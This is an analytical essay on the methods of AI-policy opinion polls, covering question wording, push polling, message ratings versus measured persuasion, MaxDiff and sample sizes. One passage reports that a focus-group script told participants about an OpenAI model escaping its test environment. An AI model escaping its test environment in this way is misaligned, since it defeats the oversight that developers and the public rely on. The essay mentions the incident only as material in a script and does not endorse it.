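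Together, the three pairings limit how many voters could like each option best. Anyone who likes the ban best should choose it both times, so if people answered consistently, it is the favourite of at most 21%. By the same logic, no regulation is the favourite of at most 8%. Guardrails won 78% against no regulation and 66% against the ban, so at least 78 + 66 − 100 = 44% of voters preferred guardrails to both alternatives.

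That is strong support, but the options weren't equally attractive. AIPI described guardrails as preventing AI from "being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", and no regulation as leaving all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The full wording of the three central questions in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) includes no counterargument, such as the possibility that guardrails might cost money or slow down useful inventions. AIPI nevertheless writes that these questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached".

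The survey's questions about local data centers show the same effect with identical wording. When the alternative was a data center with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred to ban data centers from their community. When the alternative was a data center with guardrails, 38% preferred the ban and 47% preferred the data center. The guardrails "could include" measures such as safety requirements, transparency rules and retraining for workers. They applied to the AI systems, and the list did not include limits on a data center's electricity or water use. Voters who objected mainly because of their electricity bills had little reason to change their answer, and some who did change it may have mainly wanted the retraining.

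In its press release *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) says that a data center with guardrails wins "majority support", but only 47% of voters chose it when they could refuse a data center altogether. It won 73% in a third pairing, against a data center without rules, where voters could not refuse one. AIPI's claim that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans would accept a regulated data center also comes from that pairing. When voters could refuse, Republicans accepted it by 54% to 29%, but Democrats split 44% to 44%.

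A plain question gives a different result again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed a data center near them in June and July, close to AIPI's 57%. In December 2025, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* had found 32% opposed, 36% in favour and 32% unsure. Much of the rise since then is probably real, because Annenberg's own surveys measured a 12-point increase in four months. Still, a city council could read in June that either 38% or about 60% of people opposed data centers, and both figures would be valid because they come from different questions.

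Naming the alternative can also change how many people appear to oppose something. AIPI asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and 55% supported this while 26% opposed it. A month earlier, Fox News (2026) had asked voters whether the country should coordinate with others on AI regulation or act independently, and 51% chose coordination while 49% chose acting independently. Support was similar in the two polls, but its lead was 29 points in AIPI's and 2 points in Fox's. Two likely reasons are that "act independently" sounds better than "oppose", and that 19% of AIPI's respondents said they weren't sure, while hardly anyone in the Fox poll avoided choosing. AIPI's larger lead wasn't due to a one-sided question, because AIPI included arguments against cooperation.

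### Does support survive a change of wording?

AIPI says its survey shows whether voters' preferences "survive changes in question wording". Its evidence is the eight oversight questions, on which support never fell below 59%. According to a note on methods, AIPI tested several topics in "split-sample experiments", which produced the 59% to 78% range.

Split-sample is another name for split-ballot, so each wording should have gone to only part of the sample. But the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), which break down every result by group, show 1,006 or 1,007 respondents for each of the eight questions, the whole sample give or take one person. The data-center pairings also went to everyone. AIPI may have randomised something these tables wouldn't show, such as the order of the answers, but it did not randomly assign the eight wordings.

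The eight questions also cover different proposals. The lowest figure, 59%, is for having government experts test AI models for national-security risks, and the highest, 78%, is for mandatory safeguards when the alternative is no regulation. A bill to require safety tests got 71%, and the figure for a choice between government-led and company-led standards was 62%. Someone could reasonably support one of these and oppose another, so the range reflects real differences between policies as well as the effect of wording. Each person also answered all eight questions in one sitting, so some may have repeated earlier answers just to be consistent.

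AIPI did find that most voters support many different kinds of oversight. This is useful, especially since six of the eight questions mentioned an opposing argument. AIPI concedes in the web version of its report that the size of the majority depends on the question.

The majority is also less uniform than AIPI suggests. AIPI reports that "the same majority" favours binding oversight across framings, parties, age groups and genders, but among voters aged 18 to 34, only 44% supported a formal safety review and 46% supported the testing bill. When the alternative was no regulation, 75% of the same young voters supported mandatory safeguards. The group had just 215 people, so the margin of error is at least seven points, and true support for the bill could well be above half. But the 31-point range suggests that these voters' support depends on how the question is asked.

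### A global priority, but not the likeliest cause of extinction

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction by AI should be "a global priority alongside" other large dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war. When Rethink Priorities showed the statement to Americans that year, 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. Yet when it asked 2,444 adults that April to choose the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

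Both results can be true. People can agree that something should be a priority without ranking it first, and the statement doesn't limit the number of global priorities. A person who thinks nuclear war is ten times as likely as AI to cause extinction can still want governments to work on both. Similarly, only 8% called a pandemic the most likely cause, but the other 92% presumably still care about preventing one.

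The 59% may include some acquiescence, and people clearly read the statement in different ways. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the reasons given by a new sample. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many of them objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics. About 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% thought it wasn't a threat yet. Rethink Priorities notes that "alongside" could mean that AI is as important as nuclear war or only that it belongs on the same list. Someone who rejected the comparison might still support safety rules, so the 26% who disagreed aren't all opponents of action on AI.

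Other questions about extinction produced still more numbers, including one from a YouGov poll that Rethink Priorities cites and one from YouGov (2025).

| Question | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Should reducing extinction risk from AI be a global priority? (Rethink Priorities) | 2023 | 59% agree |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction, with no time limit? (YouGov) | 2023 | 44% very or somewhat likely |
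| How likely is it within 50 years? (Rethink Priorities) | April 2023 | 22% at least moderately likely |
| How likely is it within 10 years? (Rethink Priorities) | April 2023 | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which one cause of extinction is most likely? (Rethink Priorities) | April 2023 | 4% choose AI |
| Which causes are most likely, choosing up to three? (YouGov) | August 2025 | 16% choose AI |

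YouGov allowed three choices, so its figure for AI would probably have been higher than the earlier 4% even if nobody's opinion had changed. Fear of AI may well have grown, but the last two rows don't show that it quadrupled in two years. AI came fifth in both polls, although YouGov's list was longer. In 2025 nuclear war led with 55%, followed by climate change, pandemics and asteroids.

Items also tend to get lower numbers when people choose from a list than when they are asked about each item separately, as Pew Research Center notes. This happens even with facts that people know about themselves. In a YouGov experiment, the share of Americans who said they had ever drunk orange juice was 11 points higher when the question covered only orange juice. The list probably undercounted in that case, but with policies it is harder to tell which format is closer to the truth. Good Authority, a political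 science site, describes a survey that switched from a list to separate questions between 2017 and 2019, after which support for more border patrols rose from 46% to 67%. Good Authority suggests that the new format may have led people to express attitudes they don't really have.

### Opinions formed on the spot

People can answer a question about something they have never considered by forming an opinion from cues such as the wording, the previous question and the available answers. Rethink Priorities warns that AI polls may collect such "pseudo-opinions" because the subject is complicated and new to most respondents. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 40% of Americans said they understood the issues surrounding AI not very much or not at all.

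*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, shows how unstable the answers can be. In 2024, the group ran four small surveys with about 570 Americans in total. It asked them how likely advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempowered, presented one of eleven arguments, then asked again. People answered by typing a number, moving a slider or clicking a button for a range.

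The format affected even the first answer, before anyone had read an argument: people who used buttons gave much lower probabilities than people who didn't. AI Impacts suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small numbers seem more acceptable. Buttons also record less detail. AI Impacts treated each range as roughly its geometric mean, so everyone who clicked 5–25% counted as about 11%, whether they had 6% or 24% in mind.

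The answer format also affected how much people appeared to change their minds. Slider users raised and lowered their estimates more often than the others, probably because it's hard to hit the same point twice without remembering the number. In the main survey of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Slider errors roughly cancel out in an average, but they inflate the shares who moved in each direction. A sponsor who reported only that one in five people became more worried would therefore be counting some of these errors as persuasion.

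The first survey listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. Many of those who became less worried also said they found the argument fairly compelling. Estimates rose overall in two later rounds without counterarguments. AI Impacts calls the project "small and scrappy" and did no careful error checking, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

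One of the eleven arguments was a control. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but the text said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, but third from first when people were asked how compelling the argument was.

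## Push polls and the accusation of push polling

Scott Wiener called the Chamber of Commerce's item on SB 1047 a "push poll question". Pollsters reserve the term "push poll" for a kind of fraud in which persuasion or smearing is presented as a survey and collecting answers is not the purpose. AAPOR classes push polls as "unethical political telemarketing" rather than as surveys. The professional code in AAPOR's *Standards and Ethics*, revised in June 2026, forbids political campaigning "under the guise of conducting research".

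### How a push poll differs from a message test

Suppose a campaign wants 50,000 voters to hear that a candidate took money from an AI company. Its callers say they are doing a short survey, ask whether people would be more or less likely to vote for her if they knew she had taken the money, and hang up. The voters have heard the accusation from somebody who sounded neutral, and the campaign doesn't need to record their answers.

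The signs of a push poll follow from this purpose. AAPC's *Statement on Push Polling*, from the trade body of American political consultants, puts a typical call at 30 to 60 seconds, compared with at least five minutes for even the shortest genuine survey. The calls are short because a push poller tries to reach most of the voters in a congressional district, where a pollster might interview 300. The questions are few, concern one candidate or issue, and are all strongly negative or all strongly positive. The callers usually give a false name for their organisation or none at all. According to the Insights Association's *Push polls*, from a trade body for market researchers, they also don't ask about age, sex or other characteristics that an analyst would need to interpret the answers.

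A message test can contain the same accusation as a push poll. But unlike a push poller, the campaign interviews a modest sample and studies the answers, because it wants to know whether the attack works before paying to broadcast it. In Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), produced with the climate coalition America Is All In, one message for candidates for governor attacked "Trump and Big Tech Billionaires" for building data centers that raise bills and pollute the air. It raised support by 0.6 percentage points, which put it in the 30th percentile, and Blue Rose listed it among the less effective messages. A calmer promise to keep humans in charge of decisions about health care, job applications and legal rights raised support by 1.9 points, in the 95th percentile.

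Giving people arguments doesn't turn a survey into a push poll. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents at the start to expect arguments and that the survey would take about 20 minutes.

A biased poll, unlike a push poll, is a real survey, but its wording or sample gives a misleading picture of what people think. Its sponsor needs answers from a few hundred respondents because it plans to publish the resulting percentage to influence everyone else. A push poller is trying to change the minds of the people on the phone.

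Pollsters have complained for decades that people confuse message tests with push polls. In Roll Call's *Please Don't Call It a Push Poll* (2017), the Democratic pollster Mark Mellman says that the profession has long agreed on what a push poll is, and that communication becomes very difficult if everyone uses a personal definition. But AAPOR's checklist for identifying push polls is dated. The association issued it in 2007 with telephone calls in mind and last updated it in 2015. One sign on the list is that the callers don't use a random sample, but opt-in online panels aren't random samples either. Another is a very large number of contacts, but online interviews are cheap, so ordinary polls can be large too. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports a survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, about 500 in each. AIPI published the toplines, and nothing about the poll's size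 suggests a disguised campaign. AAPOR itself warns that its criteria have exceptions.

### Applying the signs to SB 1047

The Chamber and the AI Policy Institute both had a stake in the bill, so the table applies the same test to the Chamber's poll and the institute's July poll (AI Policy Institute, 2024). It also includes Blue Rose's surveys for its report on AI and affordability.

| Sign of a push poll | Rosenblatt, for the Chamber | AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Blue Rose Research, 2025–26 |
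|---|---|---|---|
| Very many contacts | Absent: 1,005 interviews | Absent: 1,000 interviews | Large samples (2,716 to 8,559), but nowhere near mass calling |
| No random sample | Online; recruitment not described | Present: web panels | Present: web panels |
| Only one side's case | Present in the SB 1047 question | Absent | Mostly absent: paired options |
| Answers not analysed | Absent: published | Absent: published by party | Absent: published by 2024 vote |
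| Pollster hidden from readers | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sponsor hidden from readers | Present: no client named | Absent | Present: no sponsor named |

The Chamber's poll was therefore not a push poll in the professional sense. The interviews reached roughly one in 20,000 of California's more than 20 million registered voters, and the legislature and governor, not voters, would decide the bill, so the poll could not have worked as a public campaign. The Chamber wanted the percentage. It was already leading a coalition against the bill when interviewing began on 9 August, as CalChamber (2024) reported that day, and it later got the result into Politico's California newsletter.

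Wiener may have meant only that the question pushed people towards an answer, which it did. The Insights Association accepts that serious polls can include "push" questions, even ones with incorrect information, without becoming campaign advocacy. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, which co-sponsored the bill, made a broader charge, telling The American Prospect that the poll looked like "a thinly veiled attempt to manipulate public opinion".

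The way the Chamber released the result supports Olle's charge more than the interviews do. AAPOR's current code requires researchers to name the sponsor and give the exact wording when they publish, along with any preceding text that might influence the answers. The Chamber gave the newsletter the figure first and published the full results only later that day, and the memo still didn't name the Chamber as the client. Hiding a client from respondents is acceptable, since AAPOR recognises that the name could bias their answers. That reason doesn't apply to readers, because the interviews are over by the time they see the name.

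AIPI's July poll shows hardly any of the signs of a push poll. It used an opt-in panel instead of a random sample, which is a reason to doubt its precision, as with any such poll, but isn't evidence of fraud.

Complaints about bias need checking, because even respondents can misjudge a sponsor. The Institute for Family Studies says in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* that it tried to word every question neutrally. Several respondents still complained that the survey favoured the AI industry, and one accused it of being "clearly biased pro-AI". The institute was known to lean the other way, and had publicly opposed preemption, meaning federal law that would override state rules on AI.

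### Blue Rose Research and ITIF

ITIF comes close to an accusation of push polling when it calls Blue Rose's affordability report "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat", though it doesn't use the phrase "push poll". ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Some of these companies would presumably pay a tax on the biggest AI profits, which 49% of Blue Rose's respondents preferred as a way to fund help for workers. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason to check ITIF's charges against the report.

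ITIF's main charge is that the questions offered false choices. In one, respondents chose which of two priorities was more important for the government in managing AI. One was helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, through new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limited tech companies' profits. The other was giving companies incentives to keep innovating, even if they profited "while eliminating jobs in the US". Of the respondents, 58% chose helping workers, 20% chose incentives and 22% were not sure.

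ITIF is partly right. The drawback of helping workers is lower company profits, while the drawback of helping companies is lost jobs. Losing a job would hurt most respondents far more than a fall in profits, since only 38% of people in Blue Rose's December 2025 survey had a 401(k) retirement plan or an investment account. Neither option allows for the possibility that AI also raises workers' living standards. But ITIF makes the question look worse than it was by replacing the second option's benefit, "so that America outcompetes the rest of the world in developing AI", with an ellipsis. In full, each option has a benefit and a drawback. The question also asked only which priority was more important, so someone could choose help for workers and still favour incentives.

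Another pair of options deserved more of ITIF's attention. Blue Rose asked whether companies should be able to profit as much as the free market allows, or should not make unlimited profits and should pay for the jobs AI eliminates. The second option won by 55% to 24%, but it combined two policies. A voter who wanted companies to compensate workers but opposed any cap on profits could not accurately answer.

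Others trimmed the workers-and-profits question in the opposite direction. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* described the winning option as help for workers and left out the limit on profits, but quoted the other option with its harm to jobs included. Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* kept the limit on profits but left out the alternative. It said that 58% of voters agree this should be the government's "top priority", although respondents had compared it with only one other.

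ITIF also says that Blue Rose primed respondents, meaning that it influenced their views before measuring them. It cites the claim that an economy "already rigged for the elite" uses technology to "further stack the deck" against people. Blue Rose wrote those phrases for readers, in its commentary on the second slide. The related survey question asked whether things in America are "rigged for the elite" or "mostly fair for everyone", and 64% chose "rigged". Blue Rose asked that question on 8 and 9 December 2025, and asked the one about workers and profits in a separate survey on 11 March 2026. So the slides don't support ITIF's claim of priming.

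Other questions in the March survey are a more likely source of priming. The survey also asked how concerned people were about entire industries disappearing, young people finding fewer jobs, wages falling, and the government having no plan for any of this. If those questions came before the choice between workers and profits, they could have biased the answers. The slides don't give the order of the questions, although AAPOR wants researchers to disclose this kind of preceding context.

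The March survey also gives some support to another of ITIF's complaints, that Blue Rose blurs general economic worry into worry about AI. When Blue Rose asked respondents about the possibility that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, 52% were concerned. When it added "because of artificial intelligence", the figure rose to 56%. Losing a job because of AI can't be more likely than losing a job for any reason. People may dread it more than an ordinary layoff, but mentioning AI may also have prompted a few to express a worry they otherwise wouldn't have.

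ITIF's most serious charge is that Blue Rose measured how well a false claim moves voters towards Democrats. The claim is in an advertisement, and the last section of the report includes an "example transcript" of it. The transcript begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs." It then promises a guaranteed new job, protected income of up to $250,000, health care and housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. ITIF says that the 75% figure has no credible basis.

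The script cites no source for the number, and the advertisement's opening is at best misleading. Nobody can yet prove that AI won't eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, but "is projected" is a claim about forecasts that already exist, and it makes an extreme figure sound like the standard one. Predictions range from the end of all work to vast new industries, according to *AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), written for the think tank Third Way. Leadership Now Project's *Business Plan for America* cites research that up to 30% of work could be fully automated, but that figure describes what machines might do and gives no date for job losses.

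ITIF somewhat overstates what the slide shows. The slide plots an effect for every video in Blue Rose's pooled experiments but doesn't give this script's score. Respondents very probably saw the video, since the transcript is labelled an example, but there is no published estimate of its effect or of how much the 75% claim contributed.

Blue Rose doesn't appear to have replied to ITIF in public, though it has been willing to argue with critics in other cases. *Struggles with surveying nonvoters and young voters*, by Gilroy, Mitchell and colleagues, used voter files that others could check to answer analysts who had reached different conclusions about the 2024 election. David Shor, the firm's founder, discussed its AI polling before a live audience in Odd Lots' *David Shor and Byrne Hobart on the Politics of a White-Collar Wipeout*. The apparent lack of a public reply to ITIF isn't an admission,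 but it leaves the source of the 75% unexplained.

### Three complaints under one label

People who complain of push polling may mean that the result is a poor measure of public opinion, that the pollster misled the respondents, or that the sponsor used the poll to deceive the public. The Chamber's poll is open to all three complaints. Its description of the fines skewed the result and misled respondents, and the memo then said voters had a concern that the poll hadn't measured.

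Often only one of the complaints applies. AIPI's claim of "majority support" for data centers with guardrails misinformed readers but harmed no respondents. The jobs advertisement may have left some respondents believing that AI will take 75% of jobs, but Blue Rose didn't misstate public opinion on the point, because it published no figure for how many people believe this.

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who founded DeepLearning.AI, raises a different objection. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but worries about organisations that survey the public "to find whatever messages will turn people against AI". This objection would apply even if every statement in such a test were true and every respondent were treated well. It is strongest when a group campaigns on, say, water use only because its real fear polls badly, since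 listeners are then misled about why it wants a law. It is much weaker against a group that sincerely holds several concerns and begins with the one people understand best. Ng judges groups by whether their positions are consistent. A message test can't show this, so one would have to compare what a group tells voters with what it tells its own members.

### Testing a false claim

A test of a false statement can be good research into persuasion. A randomised experiment would measure the jobs video's effect on support for Democrats whether or not the 75% figure is true. It wouldn't isolate the figure's effect, because the same viewers also heard about guaranteed jobs and housing. For that, the firm would need a second video that differed only in the figure. The result also might not hold in a campaign, where an opponent or a reporter would probably challenge the figure within a day.

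But a study can be real research and still break an ethical rule. AAPOR's code forbids researchers to "unnecessarily mislead participants", which leaves room for deception that a study needs. Someone studying how false rumours about AI spread has to show people a false rumour, and can correct it before they leave. An advertiser who wants to know whether a jobs guarantee appeals to voters doesn't need to mislead them. Blue Rose could have tested the plan with a published forecast and named the forecaster. The slides don't mention any correction for people who saw the 75% figure.

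Misleading the survey respondents is also a small part of the problem. At most a few thousand of them would have seen the video, but a campaign that learns that an inflated number works has a reason to show it to millions. Testing an accurate version alongside it would add little to the survey's cost, and if that version did just as well, the campaign would have no excuse for using the inflated one.

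## Ratings of messages compared with measured persuasion

The cheapest way for a campaign to compare an accurate and an inflated version of the same claim is to ask people which they find more convincing. This measures what researchers call perceived persuasiveness, which is different from how much a message changes people's views. Measuring that change takes a randomised experiment, which needs more respondents and usually yields a smaller, less quotable number.

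The Seismic Foundation's MaxDiff test and Engagious' dial sessions both rely on ratings. The Institute for Family Studies measured agreement, which is even further from persuasion and doesn't by itself show that a statement changed anyone's mind. To learn which AI messages voters find "most compelling", it showed them statements by prominent people and counted how many agreed. For example, 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has created, and 31% disagreed. One of the two most popular statements was that AI is working "to install a rich and powerful elite".

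### High marks from people who already agree

The evidence for using ratings is mainly correlational. Dillard, Weber and Vail (2007), in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, pooled 40 results and, after correcting for measurement error, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people judged a message to be and their attitude afterwards (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They concluded that ratings are valuable when choosing messages. The persuasion researcher Daniel O'Keefe objects that this correlation comes from comparing people, while a campaign needs to compare messages.

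Suppose three people read leaflet A, rate it 9, 7 and 5 out of 10, and then put their support for a shutdown law at 8, 6 and 4. Three others read leaflet B, rate it 8, 6 and 4, and put their support at 9, 7 and 5. Across all six people, ratings and support have a correlation of 0.83. But leaflet A has the higher average rating (7 against 6), while leaflet B's readers support the law more on average (7 against 6), so a campaign that relied on the ratings would print the wrong leaflet.

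This can happen because a rating depends on the reader as well as the message. In tobacco studies, smokers who already planned to quit rated antismoking advertisements more highly than committed smokers did. They were also more likely to quit later, so the ratings could have predicted quitting even if the advertisements had no effect. Similarly, someone who already worries about losing control of AI will probably rate a leaflet about it highly and support a shutdown law, but would have supported the law without the leaflet.

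In a 2018 review, O'Keefe compared ratings with measured effects for 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58% of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance. If the pairs were independent, the margin of error would be about eight points, so the true rate could be from a half to two thirds. Across 35 studies, the average correlation between messages' ranks on the two measures was −0.05, effectively zero. Ratings may help a little in identifying the stronger message, but at 58% a campaign that relied on them would pick the weaker of two messages about four times in ten.

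*The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* used both ratings and measured persuasion to test a set of short COVID-19 messages. In two pre-tests, people rated several of the messages as significantly more persuasive than a control message. The researchers then tested four messages on separate groups. All four raised people's intentions to follow public health guidelines compared with seeing no message, but none consistently did better than a standard public health message. A message about reciprocity had looked promising, but its advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the test about two weeks later. The first result may have been a false positive, or Americans' views of the pandemic may have hardened in the meantime.

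Experimenters who want to know whether a text persuades people tend to measure attitudes directly. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, a paper on AI-written arguments, gives as a reason that people who think better of a message have not necessarily changed their attitudes.

### Eighteen messages on one scale

The Seismic Foundation ran its MaxDiff test on 20 and 21 October 2025 with Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Each of the 1,063 respondents saw fifteen screens of four messages, which makes 63,780 showings in total, or about 3,500 for each of the eighteen messages. Trippenbach and colleagues have a good reason to prefer MaxDiff to ordinary rating scales. Many people give everything a high mark on a rating scale, but in MaxDiff someone who likes all four messages still has to reject one.

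The simplest MaxDiff score is the number of times people picked a message as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by the number of times it was shown. Suppose the invented leaflet sentence about AI systems that nobody can switch off was shown 3,543 times, and people picked it as best 700 times and as worst 1,125 times. Its score would be (700 − 1,125) / 3,543, or −12 on a scale from −100 to 100.

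Each person saw each message about three times, so the 3,500 showings aren't 3,500 separate opinions. The margin of error on such a score would be roughly two to four points either way before weighting, depending on how consistently people chose, so large gaps between messages in the full sample are unlikely to be due to chance. For an age group containing a tenth of the respondents, the margin would be about three times as wide.

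The scores can't show whether any message works. Each screen adds one "best" choice and one "worst" choice, so the eighteen scores average zero whatever people think of the messages. Suppose the strongest message would raise support for a law by nine points and the weakest by six. The weakest would probably get a negative score, even though six points would be a large effect for one sentence. If all eighteen messages reduced support for the law, one would still rank first.

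Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk messaging is "ineffective across all general public demographics". A message is ineffective if people who see it are no more likely to act than people who don't, and the test couldn't measure this because it had no control group. The results support only the narrower conclusion that most groups of respondents preferred the messages on most other themes to the three about existential risk.

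In Trippenbach and colleagues' detailed results, existential risk ranked worst or second-worst of six themes for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. They overstate the consistency of this ranking in both the abstract and an online summary, where they call existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics".

Trippenbach and colleagues also describe the task in two ways. They say in one place that the aim is to identify the messages that would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and in another that respondents choose the messages they find most and least compelling. People could easily answer these two questions differently. A parent may find a warning about chatbots and suicide extremely compelling, but respond by taking away a child's phone rather than writing to Congress.

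The project's own focus groups showed this gap for jobs, the winning theme. Participants cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. This casts doubt on the paper's recommendation of jobs as a theme for mobilising the public. Trippenbach and colleagues don't report any data on petitions signed or letters sent to representatives, which could settle whether the theme prompts people to act.

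### Three sentences for a whole theme

Each of the six themes had three messages, so one very low score could pull down a theme's average. This happened to the mental health theme, which included the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." According to Trippenbach and colleagues, the other two mental health messages average zero. If the therapist message scored −30, for example, the theme would score −10. Someone who saw only the theme scores might conclude that people don't respond to warnings about mental health, when they may only have disliked one odd sentence.

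The three sentences about existential risk could also have been unlucky choices. Suppose different sentences on the same theme typically vary by ten points around the theme's average. The mean of three sentences would then have a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of 10/√3, or about 5.8 points, and a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Even with a million respondents, the researchers could shrink that margin only by testing more sentences.

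Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a limited number of messages and call for more testing, but they conclude that a message's theme matters more than its tactic, such as stating a risk plainly or telling a story. Their best evidence is that the three messages about children all did well and varied less than the messages on any other theme. That makes luck a less likely explanation for the results on children, but not for those on existential risk.

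Swayable, which tests advertisements for campaigns, is sceptical of averages like these. Its *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* gives the average performance of advertisements on each political issue but advises readers not to take much from the averages, which it says mostly reflect the quality of the messages that campaigns happened to test on each issue at the time.

A sponsor can now use a language model to produce many differently worded messages cheaply. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* did this in two experiments in May 2024, with 1,862 and 1,819 people. Each respondent saw a slightly different message with the same basic content, aim and tone. Seismic could do the same with hundreds of warnings about jobs and hundreds about extinction, adding a control group that sees neither. If the warnings about jobs still did better on average, it would be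 hard to attribute the result to one writer's choice of words.

MaxDiff might still be useful for deciding whom to approach. O'Keefe suggests that ratings may identify people who are ready to change, even though they are poor at identifying strong messages. In the Seismic test, messages about weapons of mass destruction did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while messages about children did better with women than with men. A group looking for petition signers among people who already agree with it could reasonably start from those differences, but it would need other evidence that its messages bring in anyone new.

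### The escaped model in Engagious' script

A dial test also collects ratings, and the rating at any moment depends partly on what people have just heard. In August, Engagious began with familiar problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, and then described future catastrophes. A high score for the catastrophes could partly be a lingering reaction to the OpenAI story.

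Engagious held its first round of sessions on 28 and 29 July 2026 and its second on 13 and 20 August. In July, liberals found the AI executives' warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The firm attributes the better reception in August to the story of the escape, which it calls the Hugging Face incident. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified.

The explanation is plausible, since a real event is a good answer to people who think a risk is science fiction. But the firm also changed other parts of the script. Removing the executives' warnings may have helped as much as adding the incident, and the new line about dehumanisation scored much better than the one it replaced. Two to three weeks had also passed, with more news about AI, and the conversations differed, which could have affected the scores because people in a focus group hear one another's reactions.

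Conversation also makes a focus group less informative than its size suggests. If one participant says that the story is terrifying, the other nine may become more alarmed, and the firm then learns less than it would from ten separate interviews. Engagious publishes neither the number of participants nor the dial scores, so readers can't check what it means by a "sizable" effect. Suppose each round had 40 people whose ratings typically varied by 25 points on a 100-point dial. Even if the participants didn't influence one another, the difference between the rounds would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

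To isolate the effect of the incident, the firm would need to use two scripts that differed only in that passage and assign them at random in the same week. Because everyone in a room hears the same script, it would have to assign whole groups, and four groups per round are far too few. An online experiment in which people listened alone would be easier and probably cost less per participant.

In July, participants supported all six of the firm's proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If support was already high, making catastrophe seem more plausible may have changed participants' beliefs about AI without increasing their support for regulation. Engagious treats the plausibility of catastrophe as the main problem with its July script, which makes sense if a campaign wants the public to worry about catastrophes. The July finding may be more useful to a campaign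 that only wants to pass an export control or a reporting rule.

The firm also tested a "techno-optimistic" script for the other side and found that it "contained a wide variety of weak arguments". Participants didn't believe its claims about health, longevity and the economy. As with the therapist sentence, this result shows only that one script was unconvincing, and opponents of regulation may have a better one.

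### Fearful and hopeful articles

Johanna, an Oxford master's student, randomly assigned about 1,200 Americans to four groups to compare ways of communicating existential risk from AI. Three groups each read a different article, and the control group read none. All three articles explained that future AI systems could cause catastrophes if bad people misused them or if they got out of control. The fearful article covered only the risks, the hopeful one emphasised promising ways to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

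Unlike the Seismic test, this study had a control group, and its result contradicts the claim that existential risk is an ineffective subject. All three articles significantly raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The fearful article raised people's assessment of existential risk the most. Of those who read it, 9% gave the highest of seven risk ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. But an article is much longer than a MaxDiff sentence, and Johanna measured opinions straight after people had read it. The study doesn't show that existential risk is a more effective subject than jobs, since no group read about jobs.

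The most persuasive tone depended on what Johanna measured. The fearful article most increased perceived risk and support for a six-month pause in AI development. Average support for regulation was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the three groups of readers didn't differ significantly on that question. An automatic summary posted below the study nevertheless reported that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation".

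O'Keefe's distinction between people and messages appears in these data too. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, yet average support was highest for the hopeful article. Johanna suggests that readers found the hopeful article more credible and became more confident that regulation would work. That may be right, but Johanna randomly assigned which article people read, not how they felt. People who were already worried about AI probably felt more fear while reading and would have wanted more regulation anyway.

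A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on AI risk, noted that the study used only one article for each tone, so some other feature of the articles could explain the differences. Johanna acknowledges other weaknesses, including testing too many things without robust hypotheses and having difficulty choosing the statistical analysis. Comparisons with the control group are therefore more trustworthy than the ranking of tones or the explanations based on emotions.

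### How small a difference a test can find

Johanna's three articles may well have differed in their effect on support for regulation without the study being able to detect it. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will find an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. When two groups of *n* people answer a yes-or-no question and a share *p* would say yes, the smallest difference that an experiment can detect with that reliability is about

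2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A sponsor with money for 1,000 interviews might compare three messages and a control, with 250 people in each group. If about half of people support the policy, the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of 12.5 percentage points. With groups of 300, as in Johanna's study, it gives about 11. Few single messages shift opinion that much, so a test of this size will usually find no significant difference between two decent messages.

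| Difference to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |

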